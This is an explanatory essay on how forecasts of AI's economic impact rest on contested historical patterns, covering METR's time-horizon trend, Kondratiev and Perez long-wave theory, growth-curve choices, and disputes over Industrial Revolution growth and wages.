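# How Much AI Forecasts Rely on Contested Patterns in History

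## What kinds of historical pattern are used to forecast AI?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) draw partly on technical evidence, such as test results and spending on computer chips, and partly on history. Forecasters compare AI with the Industrial Revolution or with electricity, extend curves of past growth, and count how often earlier inventions succeeded. They use history because nobody has yet observed a world in which machines can do most of people's mental work. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how technology changes over time, and much less about the machines. Economic historians contest many of the historical patterns forecasters use, and philosophers contest what any such pattern can prove about the future.

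In July 2026, Stanford University's digital economy lab released an open letter saying that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*). More than 200 people signed it, including 15 Nobel laureates (BNN Bloomberg, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact*, 2026). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development, predicted outright that superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution over the next decade.

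The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also start from history but reach a very different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to come slowly, "on the timescale of decades". In slides on the essay for the World Bank, Narayanan names the electrification of factories as the historical analogy. The economist Brad DeLong, following the economic historian Paul David, writes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that inventors had the electric dynamo in the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it.

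Both sides cite the history of electricity. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped to launch the July letter, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave society decades to adapt but that AI may give it only years, as CFi.CN's *200多专家诺奖得主联名警告* (2026) reported. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the slow spread of electricity as a guide to AI, while Korinek uses it to show how different AI may be. They hardly disagree about the history, so their dispute cannot be settled by the historical record alone.

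### What the forecasts are about

Such forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Fisher and Severini require only that it match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. The choice of event can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that employers put the machines to work.

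Transformative AI, a different forecasting target, is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The definition doesn't specify what the AI can do. Because the definition relies on a historical comparison, anyone who forecasts transformative AI needs some view of how large and how fast the Industrial Revolution was, and historians still argue about both.

AGI could in principle arrive long before AI becomes transformative, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this gap. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so their slow timeline does not depend on technical progress stalling. Laboratory breakthroughs and disappointing models are therefore weak evidence for or against their forecast.

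### Five kinds of claim

The simplest way to forecast from history is to extend a trend. The best-known example in AI comes from METR, which tests AI systems. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task at which a given AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the original data, the best systems' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sceptics also use trends. Fisher and Severini cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. A forecaster who extends either trend must assume that its causes will persist. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that a trend, unlike a law, cannot guarantee this.

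Forecasters who believe in a cycle expect a sequence to repeat. The main example is the long wave, or Kondratiev wave, a supposed cycle of about 40 to 60 years in prices or output that some economists link to successive technologies. On this view, AI may drive the next upswing. The forecaster has to assume that the process behind earlier waves still operates, and has to know where in the wave the economy is now. The evidence is limited because only about five 50-year waves fit between 1780 and today.

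A growth law goes further than a trend by applying one formula to eras that had little else in common. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's modern version is the "Law of Accelerating Returns". In his account, each technology speeds up and then levels off, but a steeper one takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the formation of the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. This requires the strong assumption that causes as different as chemistry, evolution and the chip industry all follow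 the same equation.

An analogy needs only one past case, which the forecaster claims AI resembles in the respects that matter. The choice of case can determine whether the forecast is for a temporary or a lasting boost to productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread, but once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its higher level and grew no faster than before. The dynamo represents general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and which prompt further inventions. The microscope represents tools that make discovery itself easier. Both of these kinds of technology have longer-lived effects on growth.

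Writers can also use historical analogies to make political arguments. In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Koopman (2026) objects to the comparison that the head of OpenAI prefers, fearing that a Renaissance model would leave AI to the patronage of an elite. Koopman instead wants an Industrial Revolution that spreads prosperity widely. The comparison is then a goal as well as a prediction, and its historical accuracy matters less to the argument.

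A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among similar past cases, which statisticians call the reference class. If a forecaster of AGI finds that 4 of 20 ambitious research programmes reached their goal within 50 years, the base rate is 20%. Excluding ten of the failures as too unlike AI raises it to 40%, though nothing about AI has changed. The method assumes that the frequency carries over to the new case, and that somebody can tell which cases are similar without already knowing the outcome for AI. People who argue that general-purpose technologies "usually" take decades to matter are turning an analogy into a base rate, and their reference class may contain only steam, electricity and computers.

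### Three curves that start out alike

Trends and growth laws both need a curve, and people debating AI mostly use three. The curves differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity grows.

In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same. Something that grows at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. After t years, its size is its starting size × e^(g × t), where g is the annual growth rate and e is about 2.718.

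A logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling. Its growth rate is r × (1 − size ÷ ceiling), where r is the growth rate without a ceiling, so the rate falls toward zero as the quantity approaches the ceiling. The yearly additions increase until the quantity reaches half the ceiling, called the inflection point, and then decrease.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. The rate is g × size^a, with a greater than zero. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must fail at some point. Some economists think that world output has followed a curve of this type over thousands of years, and others dispute the data.

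Three example quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 3, so r is 3%. The hyperbolic one has a = 0.55.

| Years elapsed | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 47 |

After ten years the highest and lowest figures differ by about 2%, which is far less than the errors in estimates of economic output for earlier centuries. After 50 years the hyperbolic quantity is twice the size of the logistic one and is growing at 4.4% a year, compared with 0.9% for the logistic one. The hyperbolic formula reaches infinity in year 91.

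According to Fisher and Severini, much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* came from research by the forecaster Theodore Modis, his most persistent critic. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record of human progress, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they differ only about how long the levelling off will take. Modis's own curves have not always been more accurate. He fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s that levelled off at about 72% of people, though he offered the figure only as a rough indication. Around 92% of people in the United States now use the internet.

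METR also had to choose a curve. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejected the logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is fitted. That sensitivity is a good reason not to predict when a plateau will come, but it doesn't show that there won't be one.

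### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters distinguish the inside view, which reasons from the workings of the case itself, from the outside view, which reasons from similar past cases. A homeowner estimating how long a new kitchen will take uses the inside view when adding up the steps, and the outside view when asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Base rates are the purest form of the outside view, while an analogy is an outside view based on a single past case. A trend in AI's own record doesn't fit neatly into either view, because it uses the past, but only AI's past.

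Most serious forecasts switch between kinds of pattern, and *AI 2027* is open about where it does so. Up to the end of 2026, its forecast relies heavily on extending straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect faster progress than those trends imply, because they expect AI to start speeding up AI research. They think the pace could then be about five times slower or faster than their central guess. They also describe the arrival of superhuman AI as a larger departure from past cases than a third world war would be. They use the Industrial Revolution as a comparison for the scale of the change, but their argument for its date is an inside view.

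Narayanan and Kapoor call their framework a historically grounded default, but they also make a causal argument. They argue that the obstacles to using AI lie in laws, organisations and habits, which a better-designed model cannot remove. They concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Three tests

Every claim of these five kinds raises the questions of whether the pattern is real, whether AI belongs to it, and whether it still holds.

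METR's trend shows why even a recent and carefully measured pattern needs the first of these tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, remains untested and could change the doubling time as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the rate of growth looks fairly reliable, but equal distances on the chart do not represent equal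 gains in ability.

Whether AI belongs to a pattern is a separate question, and better data on the past will not settle it. Historians could agree on every detail of how factories adopted the dynamo and still not know whether a chatbot resembles one. A forecaster has to name the feature that made the old case turn out as it did, and then show that AI shares it. For electricity, that feature was the need to reorganise the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI also requires reorganisation, and they point to the organisations, laws and norms that would have to change.

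The third test catches patterns that were once sound. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes such a case in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. In February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would grow to roughly 32 hours by December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of them are guesses. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities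 are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

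## Do economies move in long waves of technology?

Some forecasters now try to place AI in the theory of long waves, which comes mainly from the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev. From 1920 he directed the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, which studied business conditions. He sketched the theory in a 1922 book and published his evidence a few years later.

### Kondratiev's evidence

Kondratiev used 25 series of annual figures, the longest running from about 1780 to the 1920s. They covered prices, wages, interest rates, bank deposits, foreign trade, and the output or consumption of coal, pig iron and lead. Most were for England and France, with a few for the United States, Germany and the world.

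Many of these quantities grew over the period, so Kondratiev had to remove the growth before he could look for waves. *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023) reconstructs his procedure. He first fitted a smooth curve to each series: a straight line for the wages of English farm workers, a quadratic for English foreign trade, and a cubic for English wholesale prices. He subtracted the curve from the actual figures to get the deviations from trend. Then he replaced each deviation with the average of the nine years centered on it, to flatten the ordinary business cycle of about nine years. He took any slow rise and fall that remained to be a long wave. Hecht fitted the same equations with modern software and got nearly the same coefficients, so the hand calculations were sound.

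Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, list the dates that Kondratiev arrived at:

| Wave | Upswing | Downswing |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1790 to 1810–17 | 1810–17 to 1844–51 |
| Second | 1844–51 to 1870–75 | 1870–75 to 1890–96 |
| Third | 1890–96 to 1914–20 | from 1914–20 |

That makes two and a half waves, and only the longest series went back to the first. His figures for French wholesale prices started in 1858 and those for English pig iron in about 1840, so each had only one interval between peaks. The dating was also loose. Kondratiev regarded the smoothed deviations as his best evidence, but he dated the turning points by the highest and lowest raw figures. For English wholesale prices, the raw figures peak in 1814 and the smoothed deviations in 1803. The next trough is in 1849 in the raw figures and in 1830 in the smoothed deviations. Hecht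 calculates from the published dates that the average wave lasted about 48 years, ranging from 42 years for English coal output per head to 53.5 for English foreign trade.

Kondratiev noticed that many important inventions appeared during the downswings and came into wide use only when the next upswing began. But he thought that wars, gold discoveries and new technologies were products of slower movements inside the capitalist economy, not the causes of the waves. His Soviet critics, including Leon Trotsky, argued that such events came from outside the economy and did cause the waves, and if they were right, the sequence need not repeat.

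According to Day in *The Theory of Long Waves*, Kondratiev used the pattern to forecast long depressions and brief recoveries after a peak he placed at 1920. The Great Depression fits that forecast well, but one success cannot show whether the theory works or he was just lucky. The Soviet authorities imprisoned him and, in 1938, executed him.

### Schumpeter and Perez

In *Business Cycles* (1939), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed the waves to technology, an explanation that later forecasters rely on. In his account, innovations come in clusters. A few entrepreneurs succeed with new methods, imitators and investors follow, and the economy grows quickly while the new industries expand and older producers lose their markets. Once most firms have adopted the methods, profits shrink and growth slows until another cluster arrives.

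Schumpeter drew the long wave as a sine curve of about 57 years, with shorter curves of about nine and three years on top. He never measured how well the combined curve matched any data. The economist Simon Kuznets, reviewing Schumpeter's book in 1940, complained that it offered no usable statistical procedure. Kuznets also pointed out that researchers can separate a true cycle from the effects of outside events only by averaging over successive cycles, and two or three long waves give them very little to average.

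Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan researcher on innovation, developed the version of long-wave theory now discussed most in connection with AI. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* she counts five revolutions since 1771 and dates each from a single event that showed investors what the new technology could do.

| Start | Revolution | Opening event | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|---|
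| 1771 | Factories and machines | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 58 |
| 1829 | Steam, coal, iron and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | 46 |
| 1875 | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Andrew Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | 33 |
| 1908 | Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T | 63 |
| 1971 | Information and communications technology | Intel's microprocessor | 55 so far |

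Each revolution in Perez's scheme, as summarised by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, opens with an installation period of 20 to 30 years. New firms experiment, venture capitalists fund them, and speculation builds into a bubble that bursts. A deployment period of similar length follows, in which long-term investors take over from speculators, institutions adjust, and the technology spreads through the economy. Perez counts the collapse of Britain's railway mania in the 1840s and the crash of 1929 as turning points between the two periods. Investors can therefore overpay badly for a technology that later proves as important as they had hoped.

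### How averaging makes waves

Eugen Slutsky, a statistician who worked under Kondratiev at the Conjuncture Institute, published an awkward result in 1927, showing that a moving average of random numbers produces regular-looking cycles. Two neighbouring nine-year averages share eight of their nine numbers, so they cannot differ by much. The averaged series therefore rises and falls smoothly even when the original numbers jump about with no pattern.

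The length of these false waves depends on the data. If r is the correlation between one nine-year average and the next, and the numbers follow a bell curve, the averaged series rises through its mean once every 2π ÷ arccos(r) years on average. For purely random numbers r is 8/9, which gives a wave of about 13 years, far too short for Kondratiev. But deviations from an economic trend tend to persist, so that one year of high prices often follows another, and Hecht finds this kind of persistence in Kondratiev's series. If each year's deviation equals nine-tenths of the previous one plus a random shock, r rises to 0.99 and the averaged series completes a wave about every 44 years, although individual waves vary widely in length. Kondratiev's method could thus have found waves of roughly the right length in data that contained no cycle.

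His choice of trend adds to the problem. George Garvy, an economist who reviewed the work in 1943, objected that Kondratiev never explained what the trend stood for. Anyone who subtracts a cubic curve, which bends twice, from one series and a straight line from the next is deciding separately for each series how much slow movement to count as trend and how much to call a wave.

In the 1980s, the economists Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak criticized the theory that innovation drives long waves. They argued that its supporters must show that innovation causes the upswings, that clusters of innovations arrive at the right times, that their effects reach the whole economy, and that each wave brings about the next. They doubted that anyone had done so. The last requirement matters most for forecasting, because if bursts of invention followed by rapid growth have recurred for unrelated reasons,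 their timing can't be used to predict the next one.

### Prices and output

The evidence for Kondratiev's long waves is clearest in prices, but even Korotayev and Tsirel, who believe in the waves, report wide support for them in prices up to the Second World War and none afterwards. Forecasts about AI concern output and productivity, where the evidence was always weaker.

Goldstein's *The Long Wave Debate 3* compared the dates that 33 scholars gave for long waves and found a remarkable consensus. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the scholars worked with overlapping records from the same few countries, and they could all agree that prices turned down in 1873 and 1920 even if those years weren't part of a cycle. The agreement broke down after 1945, when prices and output stopped moving together. The economic historian Walt Rostow, who relied on prices, put the bottom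 of a wave in 1972, while Jaap van Duijn, who relied on industrial production, put the top of one in 1973.

In 1992 the economist Rainer Metz reported long waves in the output of eight European countries and in an index of world production. He later withdrew the findings.

Hecht defends the waves with a model that estimates the trend and three cycles of different lengths together, instead of removing the trend first. Across 16 of Kondratiev's series, the long cycle averages 49 years, ranging from 39 for English pig iron to 61 for French wholesale prices. The French prices cover only 1858 to 1925, so the estimated wave is nine-tenths as long as the whole record. The 16 series describe two or three closely linked economies over the same decades, so they are not independent tests.

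### Korotayev and Tsirel's test of world output

Korotayev and Tsirel tested for long waves more directly, by applying spectral analysis to the annual growth of world output from 1871 to 2007. Most of their data came from the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Spectral analysis breaks a series into sine waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for. The two researchers then compared each peak in the resulting spectrum with what a series of the same general persistence would produce by chance.

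A wave of 52 to 53 years appears in the original figures, but it accounts for about 5% of the variation and hardly stands out from the background. The Depression and the two world wars obscure it, and a shorter cycle of 13 to 15 years shows up more strongly. When Korotayev and Tsirel smoothed over the war years, the long wave was still not statistically significant.

They then replaced the growth rate for every year from 1914 to 1946 with a constant, using 1.5% (the average for those years) in one version and 3.2% (the average for the whole period) in another. The long wave now dominated, with a significance level of 6–7%, meaning that chance alone would produce a peak that strong about one time in fifteen. They argued that a second peak at about 17 years, almost exactly a third of the long wave's length, belonged to the same wave. Together, the two peaks reached a significance level of 4–5%,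 just inside the conventional limit of 5%.

The motive for removing the wars is reasonable, since a world war can hide a slower rhythm. But the altered years make up 33 of the 137 on record, almost a quarter, and include most of the third wave's downswing. A 5% significance level also assumes a single test chosen beforehand. Korotayev and Tsirel tried four versions of the series and then combined two peaks, and a researcher with that much freedom will get a result below 5% by luck more than one time in twenty. They wrote cautiously that they had "some grounds" for maintaining that the waves exist. Even on their favoured figures, the long wave raises or lowers world growth by at most half a percentage point.

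### Fewer than five waves

Just under five 50-year waves fit into the years since 1780, but annual figures for world output start only in 1870. For the 170 years before that, Maddison offers one estimate, for 1820. A test on world output can therefore cover about three waves today, and Korotayev and Tsirel had data for 2.6. The economist Casper van Ewijk, who looked for long waves in four countries in the early 1980s, called three an absolute minimum for spectral analysis. According to *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, critics question whether the waves exist mainly because there are too few observations.

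A record this short gives only a rough length for any long wave in it. Spectral analysis can cleanly separate only waves that fit into the record a whole number of times. In 137 years, those are waves of 137, 69, 46 and 34 years, and so on. A 52-year wave falls between two of these and is hard to distinguish from one of 45 or 60 years. Better statistics can't help much, because the analysis needs more years of data, and ten 50-year waves starting in 1780 would not finish until 2280.

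Goldstein lists datings of price waves that go back to the fifteenth century, and Hecht presents some as well. The early waves occurred in farming economies without steam engines or factories. If they are real, they are evidence against the idea that technological revolutions cause the waves, which is the part of the theory that AI forecasters need.

### What Perez claims about timing

Perez's scheme avoids much of this criticism because it doesn't require output to rise and fall on a fixed schedule. She describes surges in which a cluster of technologies passes through the same stages in the same order. The intervals between the start dates of her surges range from 33 to 63 years, and two of the four fall outside the usual summary of one revolution every 40 to 60 years.

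The four intervals between revolutions are weak evidence for the length of the fifth. They average 50 years, with a standard deviation of 13. Treating them as a sample from a bell curve gives a 95% range for the next interval of 2 to 98 years, which would put the sixth revolution between 1973 and 2069. A historian might narrow that range using knowledge of the technologies themselves, but that would be taking the inside view.

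Probably no one could have fixed the dates in advance, either. Intel designed its 1971 microprocessor for a desk calculator, and computing took decades to visibly affect the wider economy. The chip can be recognized as the start of a revolution only in hindsight, and someone looking for the next revolution in 1971 might as easily have chosen nuclear power or spaceflight.

The crash that marks the turning point has been similarly hard to identify. Installation should last 20 to 30 years, so the information revolution should have reached its turning point between 1991 and 2001. The dot-com crash of 2000 fell within that period, and deployment should have followed. Wladawsky-Berger has asked Perez from time to time since 2005 when deployment would begin, and she has consistently answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet taken place, even after the crash of 2008. She explains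 that finance and globalisation prolonged the old system of mass production and stretched the installation period. Her explanation may be correct, but it means that forecasters can identify a crash as the turning point only after deployment has followed.

Perez herself does not claim that the data prove her scheme. In *Technological Revolutions*, Perez and Murray Leach (2022) tried to pool historical data on growth and productivity but gave up because the figures were so scant and disputed. They conclude that nobody can judge rival lists of revolutions correct or incorrect, since each is a theory built around its own question. If so, the scheme can suggest what to look for in a boom, but it gives no independent reason to expect anything in a particular decade. Popper's critique of historical prediction raises the larger question of whether any cyclical theory can be scientific.

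### Where AI fits

*Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?*, an American Affairs article by writers with experience in asset management, treats AI as the probable core of a sixth wave. They argue that the fifth wave is exhausted. Smartphone sales peaked in 2018, the cost per transistor stopped falling reliably after 2014, and drug companies spend far more on research without winning more approvals. Ageing populations are also making labour scarce. They write that AI could ease several of these problems by automating work and speeding up the search for drugs and materials, but that it cannot produce a wave unless companies and governments reorganise around it.

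Other long-wave theorists had already named different drivers for the sixth wave. In *Kondratieff Waves*, a yearbook edited by Grinin, Devezas and Korotayev (2014), Leo and Simone Nefiodow write that the sixth wave has begun and is driven by health, both medical and psychological. In the same volume, Leonid and Anton Grinin expect it to start in the 2020s, also led by medicine. *Kondratieff Waves, Technological Modes, and the Theory of Production Revolutions* (Grinin 2019) puts the next great phase of innovation, built on self-regulating systems, in the 2030s or 2040s. Earlier writers had named nanotechnology and biotechnology. The theory implied that a new wave was due but not which technology would drive it, so each writer chose one that looked promising at the time.

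Perez places AI inside the fifth revolution, the information revolution that began in 1971. Her early 2024 article *What Is AI's Place in History?*, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length, distinguishes a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution. She considers AI a revolutionary technology that will create, change and destroy whole industries. But because it depends on the internet, which depends on cheap microprocessors, she counts it as a third stage of the information revolution. She compares it to electricity, which transformed cities and factories and looked like a revolution of its own. Generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel, so she assigns electricity to the age of steel and heavy engineering. She thinks AI might still prepare the way for a sixth revolution by contributing to breakthroughs in biotechnology and new materials.

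Dependence on older technology cannot by itself disqualify AI as a new revolution, because every revolution on Perez's list after the first, in 1771, depended on an earlier one. Railways needed the iron industry, and mass-produced cars needed steel and electric motors. Perez must therefore also judge how far a new technology changes the organisation of the economy, and the evidence on AI is still incomplete.

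### Railways and the dot-com boom

Another interpretation is that the AI investment boom is a bubble of the installation period. The usual comparisons are the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. In both, investors correctly expected the technology to spread but overvalued the shares. Railway shares collapsed in the second half of the 1840s, but the finished lines carried passengers and freight for generations. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while internet use kept growing.

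If AI follows the same course, a crash in AI shares will be poor evidence that the technology has failed. However, a crash that halted spending for five years would leave later users with much less than the railway investors left to Victorian Britain. Railway track lasted for decades, whereas much AI spending goes into chips, which newer ones overtake within a few years. The buildings and power connections last longer. The railway comparison also cannot show that a crash is coming, because observers can identify a bubble with confidence only after it bursts.

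### Opposite forecasts for the 2030s

These placements all use Perez's sequence or a similar one, but they imply very different things about the next decade. In the table, the sixth revolution starts in 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off the current boom.

| Placement of AI | What the sequence implies for the 2030s |
|---|---|
| Core of a sixth revolution | Installation continues, with speculation and upheaval. The crash comes between about 2042 and 2052, and broad gains follow it. |
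| Late stage of the fifth revolution | Deployment, with widely shared gains if governments change how finance and industry work. A sixth revolution is still to come. |
| Bubble at the end of installation | A crash comes first, perhaps before 2030, and deployment fills the decade. |

Waves in output give no firmer answer. Korotayev and Tsirel offered two readings of the 2008 crisis and could not choose between them. In the first, the crisis began a downswing that would last half a wave, or 26 years, and end in about 2034 to 2036, followed by faster growth. In the second, the upswing resumed in 2011 or 2012 and peaked between 2018 and 2020, so the downswing would last until the mid-2040s. The same data and method therefore allow either recovery or stagnation in the late 2030s. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* favored expansion for the decade after the crisis.

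Most of the case for AI as the engine of a new wave doesn't depend on growth coming in waves. The case made in American Affairs includes ageing workforces, costly drug research and the need for new materials, and each of these would be a reason to expect demand for AI even if growth had never followed a cycle. Without the wave, that case loses only the claim that a replacement is due because the old technologies are exhausted. Perez's forecast likewise depends far less on timing than on whether governments redirect finance towards production, which she calls the most urgent task of our time.

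## What does the Industrial Revolution show, and what do historians dispute about it?

Perez's sequence, like most long-wave schemes, opens with Britain's Industrial Revolution, the shift from handicraft to factory production that historians usually date from about 1760 to somewhere between 1830 and 1850. The definition of transformative AI also uses it as a benchmark. Economic historians dispute all three lessons that writers on AI mostly draw from the period: that growth took off suddenly, that wages lagged for decades, and that machines were the cause.

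### How sudden was the growth?

The idea of a sudden take-off had good statistical support in the 1960s. In 1962 the economists Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British output reaching back to the late seventeenth century, and concluded that output began to grow much faster than population after 1785. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts cut their growth figures sharply in 1985. According to Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003), output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 on Deane and Cole's estimates and by 29% on Crafts's. Knick Harley had also found slower growth in industry, and he and Crafts refined the estimates together in 1992. Historians now call this account of slower growth the Crafts-Harley view.

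Much of the gap comes from how the estimates adjust for prices. Deane and Cole had estimates of national income in pounds for a few benchmark years, and they had to remove the effect of price changes to get real output. Crafts (2019) explains in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* that they used an unsuitable price index. The choice of index matters because a 50% rise in money incomes doubles real income if prices fall 25%, but raises it by only two-thirds if prices fall 10%. Harley found another bias in the older index of industrial production, which gave too much weight to cotton and iron, the industries that grew fastest.

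Newer annual estimates by Stephen Broadberry and others broadly confirm that growth was slow. Using them, Crafts (2020) calculates in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker grew 0.43% a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.31% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92% from 1830 to 1860. Deane and Cole had estimated 1.3% for 1800 to 1830. Output per worker would double in 54 years at that rate, but would take more than 220 years at 0.31%. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries people associate with the period, still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, and steam power added almost nothing to productivity before 1830.

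Some historians think the revision went too far. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the estimates rest on guesses about services and small workshops, and largely miss improvements in quality. But even if Crafts and Harley are right about national output, some trades changed very quickly. National output figures for 1820 would not have revealed what had happened to cotton spinning. Similarly, AI could change programming rapidly without causing an economy-wide take-off, so weak national productivity figures are poor evidence that it is leaving programming unchanged.

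The revision also makes it harder to say what "larger than the Industrial Revolution" means. British output per worker grew about 0.6 percentage points a year faster after 1830 than in the three decades before. A country whose productivity grows at 2% a year would match that increase by reaching 2.6%, which few people would call transformative. But the same increase tripled Britain's growth rate, and tripling 2% gives 6%, a rate that no economy at the technological frontier has sustained. Most people who make the comparison are probably thinking instead of the difference between life in 1750 and life today, which took more than two centuries to develop.

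### Engels' pause

Even slow growth could have made workers better off, but the economic historian Robert Allen argues that for several decades they did not receive their share of it. He named the episode Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

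Allen explains both periods with one model. After 1800, faster technical progress raised the demand for capital, including housing and cities as well as machines. Capital and labour were poor substitutes, so owners of scarce capital earned more. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and profits rose from about a fifth of national income to over two-fifths. Property owners saved and invested part of that extra income. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with productivity.

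Allen also ran the model with parts of the history removed. Without faster productivity growth, inequality did not rise, because there was no growth to share. Without population growth, the pause disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip a rapidly expanding workforce. The pause therefore depended on a population boom as well as on the machines, and rich countries today have no such boom. An AI forecaster could reply that AI systems are a fast-growing workforce. AI would then resemble the population boom more than the machines, and the prospects for wages would be worse than the comparison with machines implies.

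### Which prices, and whose wages?

Crafts found that Allen's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker for 1780 to 1840, not 46%. He also lists how much real wages rose over the same years according to four series. One, by Charles Feinstein, is the source of Allen's 12%. Another is Allen's own, which his 2009 paper also used. It divides Feinstein's money wages by a cost-of-living index that Allen published in 2007.

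| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Compared with output per worker (39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 27 points behind |
| Allen | 18% | 21 points behind |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 4 points behind |
| Clark | 46.5% | 7.5 points ahead |

The economic historian Gregory Clark believes that workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than capitalists did. His result depends heavily on a new index of consumer prices. Allen accepts some of its components and rejects others, and says that an index combining the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's is much closer to Feinstein's. He also says that Clark's wages show a pause, though a weaker one. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of workers hired by the year, so they did not have to guess how many days a day labourer worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the optimistic series, so the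 spread in the table does not mean that the truth lies in the middle.

Wage trends also depend on location. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, contrasts Clark's account, in which English real wages were about 50% higher in the 1860s than a century earlier, with London, where industrial growth seems only to have kept working-class living standards at their 1730 level.

Crafts then asked which prices suit which question. Workers care what their wages will buy, so living standards depend on wages divided by the cost of living. How the nation's income divides between workers and owners depends on a different calculation:

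labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

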